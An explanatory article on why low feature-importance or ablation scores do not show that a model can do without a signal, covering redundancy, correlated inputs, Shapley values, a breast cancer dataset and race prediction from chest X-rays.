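# Why low attributed importance does not show a model can do without a signal

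## What an importance score measures and what it leaves out

An importance score is a number that assigns part of a machine-learning model's output or accuracy to one input or internal component. The input might be a patient's age or a patch of an X-ray, and the component might be a single unit in a neural network. Researchers also call this method attribution and use it to find faults in models and to see which information a model relies on.

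A low importance score is weak evidence that a model can do without a piece of information, or that deleting a component would remove an ability, as simple arithmetic shows. Yet many people treat a score near zero as proof. This inference is tempting when someone has to show that a model lacks something. For example, a bank may want to show that its credit model ignores gender, or an AI developer may want to show that its language model no longer contains knowledge of how to make a weapon.

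### Signals and carriers

A signal is information about some fact, such as a diagnosis or a person's gender. A carrier is an input variable or internal component through which a signal reaches the model's output. A job applicant's gender may reach a hiring model's output through a field marked "gender", a first name, or the name of a women's college. The first name and the college name are proxies, which are carriers that correlate with the signal closely enough to substitute for its obvious source. A signal with more than one carrier is called redundant.

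An importance score applies to one carrier of a signal, such as a single feature, but people usually want to know about the signal itself. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, illustrate the difference with genes that rise and fall together. A model that predicts a disease may use only one of them. An engineer debugging that model can rightly score the others at zero, but a scientist studying the disease should not, because all of the genes contain the same information about it.

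The question "can the model do without it?" runs four different questions together:

1. Does this trained model's output change if somebody alters one carrier?
2. Would a model retrained without that carrier do worse?
3. Could a new classifier still read the signal from what remains?
4. What happens if every carrier goes?

The answers can differ for the same model and data. For example, a hiring model retrained without the gender field may predict job performance as well as before, while a classifier trained on the remaining fields still recovers each applicant's gender.

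### Four scores

In the formulas below, $f$ is the model, $X_j$ the carrier under study, $X_{-j}$ all other inputs and $Y$ the correct answer. The loss $L$ measures how wrong an output is, and $E$ is an average over the data.

**Permutation importance** is the rise in error when somebody shuffles one column of the data, so that each example receives another example's value $\tilde{X}_j$:

$$PI_j = E[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))]$$

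Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before it, instead of the difference, and call this ratio model reliance. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the model's loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss stays the same.

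**Leave-one-out with retraining** is the rise in error when somebody deletes the column and trains a new model, $f_{-j}$, on the rest:

$$LOO_j = E[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))]$$

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced this score as "leave-one-covariate-out" (a covariate is an input variable). Fisher and colleagues point out that because the score compares two models, it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. It describes the training procedure, and the original model may rely heavily on a variable even when a model trained without it predicts just as well.

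**Ablation** is the change in performance when somebody overwrites a carrier's value with a substitute $a$ and leaves the rest of the model as it was:

$$\Delta_j = E[L(Y, f(a, X_{-j}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))]$$

For an internal component, the same formula applies with the component's activation replacing $X_j$. The substitute may be zero, the carrier's average, or the carrier's value on another example. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the loss against the intact model's outputs, while other researchers measure it against the correct answers. The two measures are the same for a model that is always right.

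**The Shapley value** is a carrier's average contribution over all the orders in which carriers could join the model. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953, as Hart (2008) notes in *Shapley Value*, to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With $n$ carriers, and with $v(S)$ for what a set $S$ of them achieves together, the formula is

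$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of carriers that does not contain $j$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the carriers in $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines $v(S)$ as how much the carriers in $S$ improve prediction over a constant guess.

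All four scores depend on a decision about what it means for a carrier to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing these scores, similarly notes that a score measures reliance under one kind of intervention rather than statistical dependence in general.

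### One label, n copies

Suppose a label is equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and a model receives $n$ inputs, each an exact copy of the label. The model outputs yes if at least one input is 1, so it is always right.

Setting one copy to zero does not change the model's output. If the label is no, the copy was already zero. If the label is yes, the other $n-1$ copies still hold a 1 and the model still outputs yes. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the ablation score is exactly zero, and by symmetry it is zero for every copy. Setting all the copies to zero makes the model always output no, which is right half the time. Accuracy falls to 50%, so the copies together account for all of the model's accuracy above chance.

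A new model trained on the remaining $n-1$ copies is also perfect, so each copy's leave-one-out score is zero. In this example, the answers to the four questions are that zeroing one copy changes nothing, a model retrained without it does no worse, the signal can be fully recovered from the remaining copies, and removing every copy reduces the model to guessing.

Shuffling one copy lowers accuracy to 75%. When the label is yes, the other copies still produce the right answer. When the label is no, the shuffled copy holds a 1 half the time, and a single 1 makes the model output yes, so the error rate is ½ × ½. The other copies still carry the full signal, so these errors come from the false 1s. Li and Janson call this effect "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of information the model was using. They propose substituting the constant that harms performance least. In this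 example that constant is zero, and the importance score returns to zero.

Spoofing can also dominate importance scores in real models. Li and Janson compared substitutes on a task in which the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the gap under the best constant was only 11.1% of the gap under zeroing and 17.7% of the gap under a value borrowed from another input, so much of the importance measured by such ablations is disruption. Using the best constant removes a source of inflated scores, but it doesn't help with the copies, because deleting any one carrier truly has no effect.

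The zeros also depend on which perfect model was trained. A model that uses only the first copy is just as accurate, but zeroing that copy lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points, while zeroing any other copy has no effect. Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range of a score across all models in a class that predict about equally well. Here the first copy's ablation score would range from 0 to 50 points.

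The Shapley value comes out above zero, but it shrinks as copies multiply. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy of the model when the copies in $S$ are intact and the others are zero, minus the 50% that the model gets with no copies at all. Then $v$ is 0 for the empty set and 0.5 for every other set. Line the copies up in random order and let them join one by one. The first to arrive lifts accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the rest add nothing. Any given copy comes first with probability $1/n$, so

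$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \times 0.5 = \frac{0.5}{n}$$

With 50 copies, each gets 0.01, or one percentage point. Shapley values always sum to the total, so the shares add up to the full 50 points, but each copy looks unimportant on its own.

Catav and colleagues give an example in which this dilution reverses a ranking. The answer is yes when $f_1$ is true and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is true. When the value function is the information that the inputs supply, the Shapley values are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three duplicates of $f_1$ lowers its value to 0.15 and raises the values of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18 each. As a result, $f_1$ ranks below $f_2$ and $f_3$, even though every yes still requires it. If a scientist suspects one biological mechanism and so measures many proteins connected with it, the extra measurements make each protein look less important.

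Leave-one-out scores drop further, to zero. In Altmann's simulation in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, two inputs that each mattered as much as two others lost almost all their leave-one-out importance when their correlation was 0.99, though their permutation importance in a random forest rose. Measurements of real tumours are correlated strongly enough to produce similar effects.

Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either rock were taken away, the other would still break the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The remedy is to remove carriers in sets, but the number of sets grows quickly. Fifty carriers make 1,225 pairs and about $10^{15}$ possible sets. If all fifty are exact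 copies, removing even 49 of them leaves accuracy at 100%, so only the test that removes all fifty shows that the model needs the signal.

It is less clear how often large models contain anything so extreme. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components that do the same thing usually add together, so each one's effect can be measured. Researchers had already found something similar, though. Some of the attention heads that move information between words in a language model become active only after another component has been lost.

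### The same example in bits

Information theory distinguishes the information a carrier contains about a label from the information it adds to what is already known. A yes/no label $Y$ has one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely. The mutual information $I(Y; X_1)$ is how much learning $X_1$ reduces that uncertainty. The conditional mutual information $I(Y; X_1 \mid X_2)$ is how much learning $X_1$ reduces the uncertainty that remains once $X_2$ is known.

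When $X_1$ and $X_2$ are copies of the same signal, learning $X_1$ alone settles the label, so $I(Y; X_1) = 1$ bit. Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ adds nothing, so $I(Y; X_1 \mid X_2) = 0$ bits. Both values are correct. Testing $X_1$ by itself corresponds to the first, and leave-one-out with retraining to the second. Covert and colleagues prove that, for an optimal model with a suitable loss, their version of the Shapley value is a weighted average of the information an input adds to each possible set of other inputs. Here, that average is half a bit for each copy.

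*MCIR* (2026) proposes a score based on conditional information and proves that the score is zero for any input that the chosen comparison inputs fully determine, including an exact duplicate. The paper also states that the score does not distinguish an original from its copy. If each is used as the comparison for the other, both get zero.

### Exclusive-or

A test that examines inputs one at a time can miss signals that are informative only in combination. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is yes when exactly one of them is 1. Given $X_1$ alone, the label is still equally likely to be yes or no, because it also depends on $X_2$, so $I(Y; X_1) = 0$ bits. Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ determines the label, so $I(Y; X_1 \mid X_2) = 1$ bit. A screening method that scores each input separately would discard both, and no model could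 then do better than guess.

The table gives the scores for both examples in percentage points of accuracy.

| | One of 2 copies | One of 50 copies | One of 2 exclusive-or inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when set to zero | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Loss when shuffled | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Loss when left out, with retraining | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gain when used alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 1 | 25 |
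| Loss when all carriers go | 50 | 50 | 50 |

One of two copies of a signal and an input to an exclusive-or each get a Shapley value of 25 points, but the model can do without only the copy. A single Shapley value, whatever its size, therefore does not show whether a carrier is dispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this for whole models: two models with identical outputs each receive half the credit, although either is redundant. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes more generally that no single score can show both whether an input is informative on its own and whether it is informative given the rest. A doctor may want to know both about a blood marker, because the first bears on the disease and the second on whether the test is needed.

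Averaging over contexts blurs the difference between copies and exclusive-or inputs, and some statisticians have replaced the average. Catav and colleagues take the largest contribution a carrier makes in any context. That gives every copy and every exclusive-or input 50 points, however many duplicates there are, so it is a good guide to whether a carrier ever matters but not to whether the model can do without it. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, take the smallest contribution to detect redundancy, and every copy correctly gets zero. But their proof requires that a carrier which adds nothing in one context also adds nothing once more carriers are present, and exclusive-or breaks that condition. Each exclusive-or input contributes nothing alone, so its minimum is zero even though the model needs it. Zheng and Raskutti extend the method to attention heads and other internal components,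 where the condition rests on assumptions about the model's structure that would need checking.

### One input in 10,000

All of these scores average over examples as well. Suppose an internal component matters only when an unusual phrase appears, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. On those inputs the model is right with the component and wrong without it; on all others the component makes no difference. Its mean effect on accuracy is

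$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1 + \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000} \times 0 = 0.0001$$

or a hundredth of a percentage point. If the component adds this much whatever else is present, its Shapley value is also 0.0001. Each of the fifty copies, any of which the model could lose without consequence, scores a hundred times higher.

A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no case of the phrase, and the measured score is then exactly zero. Even if the effect is estimated correctly, the component may be discarded, because researchers who map a model's internal mechanisms commonly keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold. Mueller notes that this threshold is often arbitrary. The same ablation would have an effect of 1, the largest possible, on a test set in which every input contains the phrase, but somebody would have to suspect that the phrase matters before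 building that set.

The choice of loss can also hide an input that carries a signal. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which one input determines the target's average and another determines only its spread. The best model under squared error predicts the average and ignores the second input, so that input's permutation score is zero. Estimating the chance of an extreme value, however, requires the second input.

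### Two errors

A leave-one-out score of zero can show that the carrier adds no information about the target beyond what the other inputs supply. Ewald and colleagues prove this for cases where the original and retrained models are both optimal under cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. Such a score is then a good reason to stop collecting the carrier, but the finding holds only while the other inputs stay in place.

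Low importance scores can mislead an investigator in two ways. First, the model may need a signal even though it can do without any single carrier of it. Each carrier then scores near zero, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the model does not need the signal. Joint removal, meaning the removal of several carriers of the same signal at once, can expose this mistake, provided that the investigator has found enough of them. Second, the model may need a carrier that has a low score. This happens when the investigator tests the carrier alone although it works only in combination with others, or averages over inputs on which it rarely acts. The investigator then deletes something the model cannot replace. Removing more carriers does not correct this mistake. The investigator has to test the carrier in combination with the others it works with, and on the inputs where it acts.

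## Breast cancer data: an accurate classifier in which no measurement looks important

The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant. Each tumour has 30 measurements of cell nuclei seen under a microscope. They cover ten properties, such as radius, perimeter, area and texture. Each property is recorded as an average over the nuclei, the standard error of that average, and a "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest. The radius of a round nucleus fixes its perimeter and area, so several of the 30 measurements hold nearly the same information about size.

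### The demonstration

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* is a tutorial from the developers of a widely used machine-learning library. They train a random forest of 100 decision trees on 426 of the tumours and test it on the other 143. The forest classifies about 97% of the test tumours correctly. Calling every tumour in the dataset benign would be right 63% of the time.

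The developers then shuffle one measurement at a time and see how far accuracy falls. On the training tumours, the largest fall is 0.012, or about five tumours out of 426. On the test tumours, where a single tumour changes accuracy by 0.007, the changes look like random variation. The 30 measurements together raise accuracy by about 34 percentage points, yet the highest-scoring one appears to contribute only about one point.

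In the second half of the tutorial, the developers cluster the measurements by how strongly they correlate. They keep one measurement from each cluster and train a new forest on those. Its test accuracy is again 97%.

The first result arises because a random forest spreads its use of a signal across the measurements that carry it. At each split, a tree can choose from only about five of the 30 measurements, picked at random. If worst area is not among them, the tree can split on worst perimeter or worst radius and get almost the same result. Altmann gives the everyday example of a forest that predicts heart attacks from a person's weight yesterday and their weight today, where some trees use one weight and some use the other. Shuffling worst area therefore affects only the splits that use it. The forest averages its trees, and its classification changes only if the average crosses the threshold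 between benign and malignant. If shuffling lowers a tumour's predicted probability of being malignant from 95% to 80%, the forest still classifies it as malignant, so accuracy stays the same.

The second result follows because the discarded measurements were near-duplicates of those kept. The developers use rank correlation, which compares how two measurements order the tumours instead of comparing their values. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the relationship is not a straight line, but both measurements put round nuclei in the same order and end up in the same cluster. With only 143 test tumours, though, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the discarded measurements may have held a little extra information that this test could not detect.

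Shuffling a kept measurement should now reduce accuracy more, because the new forest has no close substitute for it. scikit-learn presents the scores from this second forest as the meaningful ones, but each score now measures what a whole cluster contributes. The code assigns that score to whichever member of the cluster comes first in the table and drops the others. Mean radius is the first column, so the code keeps it. If the columns had been in another order, worst area might have looked important and mean radius would have been absent.

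### Why shuffling and retraining disagree

A linear model shows exactly how far two importance scores can differ. Suppose the outcome is

$$Y = bX_1 + cX_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $r$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Suppose also that the trained model has found $b$ and $c$ exactly, so that its only error is $\varepsilon$.

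Shuffling replaces $X_1$ with a value $\tilde{X}_1$ from another row. The model's error becomes $b(X_1 - \tilde{X}_1) + \varepsilon$. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2, and the mean squared error rises by

$$b^2\,E[(X_1-\tilde{X}_1)^2] = 2b^2$$

The correlation $r$ does not appear in this result.

Now drop $X_1$ and train a new model on $X_2$ alone. The best linear prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $rX_2$, so the new model gives $X_2$ the weight $c + br$ and in this way recovers most of what $X_1$ supplied. Its error is $b(X_1 - rX_2) + \varepsilon$. The part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ cannot predict has variance $1 - r^2$, so the mean squared error rises by

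$$b^2\,(1-r^2)$$

With $b = 1$ and $r = 0.99$, shuffling gives 2 and retraining gives 0.0199, a hundredfold difference for the same input and data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove versions of both results for linear models fitted by least squares. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the retraining result for any number of inputs as $b^2$ times the variance in $X_1$ that the other inputs don't explain.

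The figure of 2 measures how much worse the existing model would do if somebody fed it unrelated values of $X_1$. The figure of 0.0199 measures how much worse prediction would become if the data no longer included $X_1$. A hospital deciding whether to stop measuring something needs the second figure, but an engineer who fears that a sensor will fail while the model is in use needs something closer to the first.

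The table adds two further operations, for $b = c = 1$.

| Operation | Rise in squared error | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle $X_1$ | $2b^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffle $X_1$ only among rows with the same $X_2$ | $2b^2(1-r^2)$ | 2 | 0.0398 |
| Drop $X_1$ and retrain | $b^2(1-r^2)$ | 1 | 0.0199 |
| Drop both and retrain | $b^2+c^2+2bcr$ | 2 | 3.98 |

The last row measures how much the shared signal contributes. At $r = 0.99$ the two leave-one-out scores add up to about 0.04, while the score for removing both inputs is 3.98. Hooker and Mentch point out that nobody can work out this joint score from the scores of single inputs. They say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or permute pairs of inputs together and retrain the model.

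Scikit-learn's shuffling scores were so low, even though shuffling ignores correlation, because $b$ depends on the trained model. A model can divide its weight among inputs in many ways. Suppose $k$ inputs are identical and the model gives each a weight of $1/k$. Shuffling one then raises the squared error by $2/k^2$, which is 0.02 for ten copies. If the model relied on a single copy, shuffling that copy would raise the error by 2. Random forests tend to spread their reliance across such copies.

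### Inputs that cannot occur

Shuffling has another fault, which tends to push scores up. A shuffled row may describe something impossible, such as a nucleus with a tiny radius and a huge area. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The model was not trained on such cases, so it has to extrapolate, and its predictions for them count towards the importance of pregnancy.

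To see what a forest does where there are no data, they generated an outcome that depended on $x_1$ alone and added an irrelevant input, $x_2$, that had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forest's predictions correctly did not depend on $x_2$. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree predicted an average from one end of the data, and for some trees it was the wrong end. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many points into those corners and changed the predictions sharply, so the irrelevant input looked important.

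In a larger simulation with ten inputs, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated inputs above three independent ones with the same true coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Linear models kept the right order, because a straight line fitted to the data continues correctly into regions with no data. The effect also changed a ranking in a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from real data. Temperature looked important when it was shuffled in the existing forest, but unimportant when a new forest was trained on the shuffled data.

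Hooker and Mentch, who later revised the paper with Zhou, recommend retraining or restricted shuffling, in which the new value has to be plausible given the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) develops three restricted shuffling methods and reports that they identify the truly important variables far better than unrestricted shuffling. But restricting the shuffle replaces the original score with a different one. In the linear example the new score is 0.0398, exactly twice the retraining score. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that under squared error, restricted shuffling and retraining measure the same quantity apart from that factor of two. Restricting the shuffle avoids impossible nuclei, but it gives a score near zero to every measurement with a close stand-in.

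### What Shapley values do with correlated inputs

Some statisticians have recommended Shapley values for correlated inputs because these values divide shared credit among the inputs instead of giving it to none of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree. They show that, for squared error, a Shapley value is a weighted average of leave-one-out scores over all the smaller models one could build from the inputs. Most of those models predict badly, and they see no reason why an input's importance should depend on its role in them. A leave-one-out score is also easier to interpret, and estimating a Shapley value can require refitting a model thousands of times.

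Shapley values can mislead in two ways when inputs are copies of one another. Dividing credit among many copies makes each look unimportant, and an input that the formula does not use can still receive credit. Suppose ten identical inputs have variance 1, and the outcome is the sum of nine of them. The outcome is nine times the common value, so its variance is 81. Shapley values divide this equally among all ten inputs, so the unused one receives 8.1. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question, because the unused input does predict the outcome perfectly.

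This ambiguity has produced two versions of the Shapley value. Both require software to fill in values for the inputs not yet added to the model. For the marginal version, also called interventional, it draws those values at random from the whole dataset. For the conditional version, it draws them from cases that resemble the one being explained on the inputs already present.

Suppose a model outputs $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, the correlation is again 0.99, and both inputs equal 1. The average output is 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide. The marginal method gives all of it to $X_1$, because changing $X_2$ never changes the output. Under the conditional method, knowing only that $X_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.99. $X_2$ therefore gets 0.99 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, for an average of 0.495. $X_1$ gets the remaining 0.505.

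An auditor should look at the marginal value to learn whether a lender's formula uses a postcode, and at the conditional value to learn whether lending decisions follow the postcode by any route. A marginal score of zero for gender is compatible with predictions that track gender closely through proxies. *MCIR* notes that the two versions measure different things, so their disagreement does not show that either has failed. Both have practical weaknesses. The marginal version queries the model on the same impossible cases as shuffling does. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the inputs depend on one another, which is hard to get right when there are many of them.

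### An impossibility theorem for rankings

So far the model has stayed fixed while the score changed. The reverse also causes trouble, because retraining on the same data can reorder the inputs under a single score. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs can have all of three properties once retrained models disagree about the order of a pair:

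- **Faithful:** if a model's score for one input is higher than for another, the ranking puts that input first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one input of every pair first, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose worst perimeter has a higher importance score than worst area in one trained model and a lower score in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say perimeter. A stable ranking must then put perimeter first for both models. But area has the higher score in the second model, so a faithful ranking must put area first there, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts area first.

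Caraker and colleagues show that retrained models can disagree about the importance of two inputs that play exactly symmetric roles. Swapping the inputs inside a trained model produces another model that is equally accurate but has the two importance scores exchanged. Real inputs are rarely that symmetric, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often retrained models disagree, which has to be measured.

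XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. When the first tree picks one of two similar measurements, it captures most of their shared signal, so later trees gain less from the other. Across 50 XGBoost models trained on the Wisconsin data, worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, switched order under Shapley values at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points, with a correlation of 0.82, switched only 2% of the time because one is clearly more important than the other. For the order to be this unstable, the inputs must therefore be about equally important as well as highly correlated.

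Permutation scores were less stable than Shapley values. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 91% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons under permutation, compared with 41% under Shapley values. Part of this instability came from the test data, because each model had its own split of the tumours into training and test sets. In a related experiment with Shapley values, using the same test set for every model reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

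Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of inputs, with a correlation above 0.5, whose less common order of importance appeared in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest.

The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is only just above the threshold. But the survey can also overcount. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and one such pair is enough for the whole dataset to count as unstable. A dataset with dozens of these pairs would probably be counted, which may explain some of the rise in unstable datasets as the number of inputs grows.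 The survey shows that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but it does not show that most rankings of most inputs are unreliable. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the researchers found three correlated groups and no unstable pairs.

The theorem assumes nothing about how models work beyond the disagreement between them, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Their numerical bounds require further assumptions. For boosted trees, they derive that the favoured input's score exceeds its twin's by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, assuming a particular formula for how often trees split on each input and scores proportional to those counts. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted factor is 5.26, but the measured ratio of split counts was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 1.90 for trees six levels deep. Lean can confirm that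 the factor follows from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy them, and the researchers describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Their result for random forests, that the scores of twin inputs converge as the number of trees grows, rests on an informal argument that they did not test.

### Averaging over retrained models

Because the three properties conflict, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages each input's Shapley values across them, and reports a tie between inputs whose averages it cannot distinguish. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

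Averaging helped less on the Wisconsin data. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 45% with averages of ten and 30% with averages of 25. It reached zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so they had no second average to compare with the first. Their formula implies that this pair needs about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

Averaging importance scores over several models gives a ranking that another laboratory could reproduce, but it loses information about any particular model. If a bank has deployed one model that relies on income and not on the debt ratio, an average over 25 others will hide that fact. Averaging also does not undo dilution. If every model spreads a signal over ten measurements, the average score for each measurement will still be low, and a reader may trust the low scores more because they are now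 stable.

### Removing the correlation from the score

Another approach estimates how important an input would be if it were not correlated with the others. For a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman divide the leave-one-out score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs do not explain. In the example above, dividing 0.0199 by 0.0199 gives $b^2 = 1$. The corrected score measures how strongly the outcome depends on $X_1$ in the formula, and it is zero for an input that the formula ignores.

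The division makes the estimate less precise as the correlation rises, because both numbers in it shrink towards zero. With perfect copies the ratio becomes 0/0, and how much each copy matters cannot be determined from any amount of data. Verdinelli and Wasserman think the right answer in that case is "cannot be estimated" rather than a small number.

For nonlinear models they define a decorrelated score, which averages the model's behaviour over all combinations of $X_1$ with the other inputs, as if $X_1$ were independent of them. This average again includes impossible combinations. In one of their simulations, a second input was roughly three times the square of the first, so most combinations of the two never occurred. The decorrelated score was far too low because there was no data in those regions to fit the model. They call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and ultimately recommend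 a slightly modified leave-one-out score.

Du and colleagues also remove correlation. They transform the inputs into new variables that are independent of one another, score those, and then pass the scores back to the original inputs according to how strongly each is tied to the new variables. For a linear model in which the outcome depends on $X_1$ alone and $r = 0.99$, their method gives $X_1$ a score of 0.51 and $X_2$ a score of 0.49, where Verdinelli and Wasserman's correction gives 1 and 0. Du and colleagues intend their scores to describe which measurements carry the signal, while the correction describes which ones the model's formula uses. They advise against using their scores to choose which inputs to keep. The 0.49 would be a poor reason to go on collecting $X_2$, which adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. The scores also depend on which transformation the investigator chooses.

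### Scoring groups

Grouping comes closest to testing whether a model needs a signal, because it removes an input's stand-ins along with the input. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, dropping it, retraining the model and recording the loss, then adding the input that correlates most strongly with the group and repeating the process with the whole group dropped. The loss never falls as the group grows, and a sudden rise shows when the stand-ins have all been removed. In the linear example, the loss jumps from 0.0199 to 3.98 at the second step. For worst area in the Wisconsin data, the sensible next candidates would be worst perimeter and worst radius.

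The investigator can no longer distinguish between measurements within the group. From a high score for "size of the nucleus", they cannot tell whether to measure radius or area, although the choice hardly matters for near-duplicates.

Group scores that skip the removal step take less computation but measure something else. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole group by how consistently its members rise and fall with the model's output. This avoids counting duplicates several times and needs only one pass through the data. But this kind of score misses relationships that change direction. If the output is the square of an input distributed symmetrically around zero, the rises and falls cancel and the input gets the neutral score of one half, even though it determines the output.

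All grouping methods also depend on finding the right group, and pairwise correlation can miss it. Suppose there are 25 independent inputs with variance 1, and a twenty-sixth that is their sum divided by five. Its correlation with each of the others is only 0.2, so a clustering step like scikit-learn's could easily leave it in a cluster of its own. But the other 25 together determine it exactly, so a model retrained without it loses nothing. A safer way to look for substitutes is to train a model to predict the input from all the others at once, which in this example it would do without error.

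## Chest X-rays: race can be predicted whichever part of the image is removed

The tumour data had 30 columns, and clustering them by correlation was enough to find near-duplicates. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and nobody knows in advance which of them carry the same signal.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can accurately predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, though radiologists widely believe the image does not reveal it. They then removed one part of the image after another to locate the information, but could not trace it to any region or feature.

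The researchers worked mainly with three collections of chest X-rays, about 680,000 images in all: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and one from Emory in Atlanta (90,518). They used patients' self-reported race as the label because they treat race as a social category, not a biological one.

They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC for Black patients is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

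On X-rays, the AUCs for predicting race ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. They stayed at 0.91 or above in external validation, where the researchers tested each network on a different collection of images from the one it was trained on. A network that had learned only the quirks of one hospital's images would fail this test. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

### Looking for the source

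The obvious explanation is that networks detect characteristics that differ between racial groups on average, such as body size or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested how well these characteristics predict race without the image, and how well networks predict race from damaged images.

| What the classifier received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray (Black patients) | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
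| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray without its brightest pixels, such as bone (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-ray with the regions marked by saliency maps hidden | at least 0.67 |

Even together, the patient characteristics predict race far less well than the image does. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing data often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of that drop. Among patients with no disease finding, the AUC was still between 0.91 and 0.95, so disease cannot be the main source of information about race.

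The researchers also filtered the X-rays to separate broad shapes from fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps the shapes and removes the detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the filter had removed almost everything. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. The networks could therefore predict race from either the shapes or the detail without most of the other.

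The researchers also divided each image into a 3×3 grid. Removing any one of the nine patches made little difference to how well the model predicted race. Some patches held little information about race, but in most cases the model could predict race almost as well from a single patch as from the whole image.

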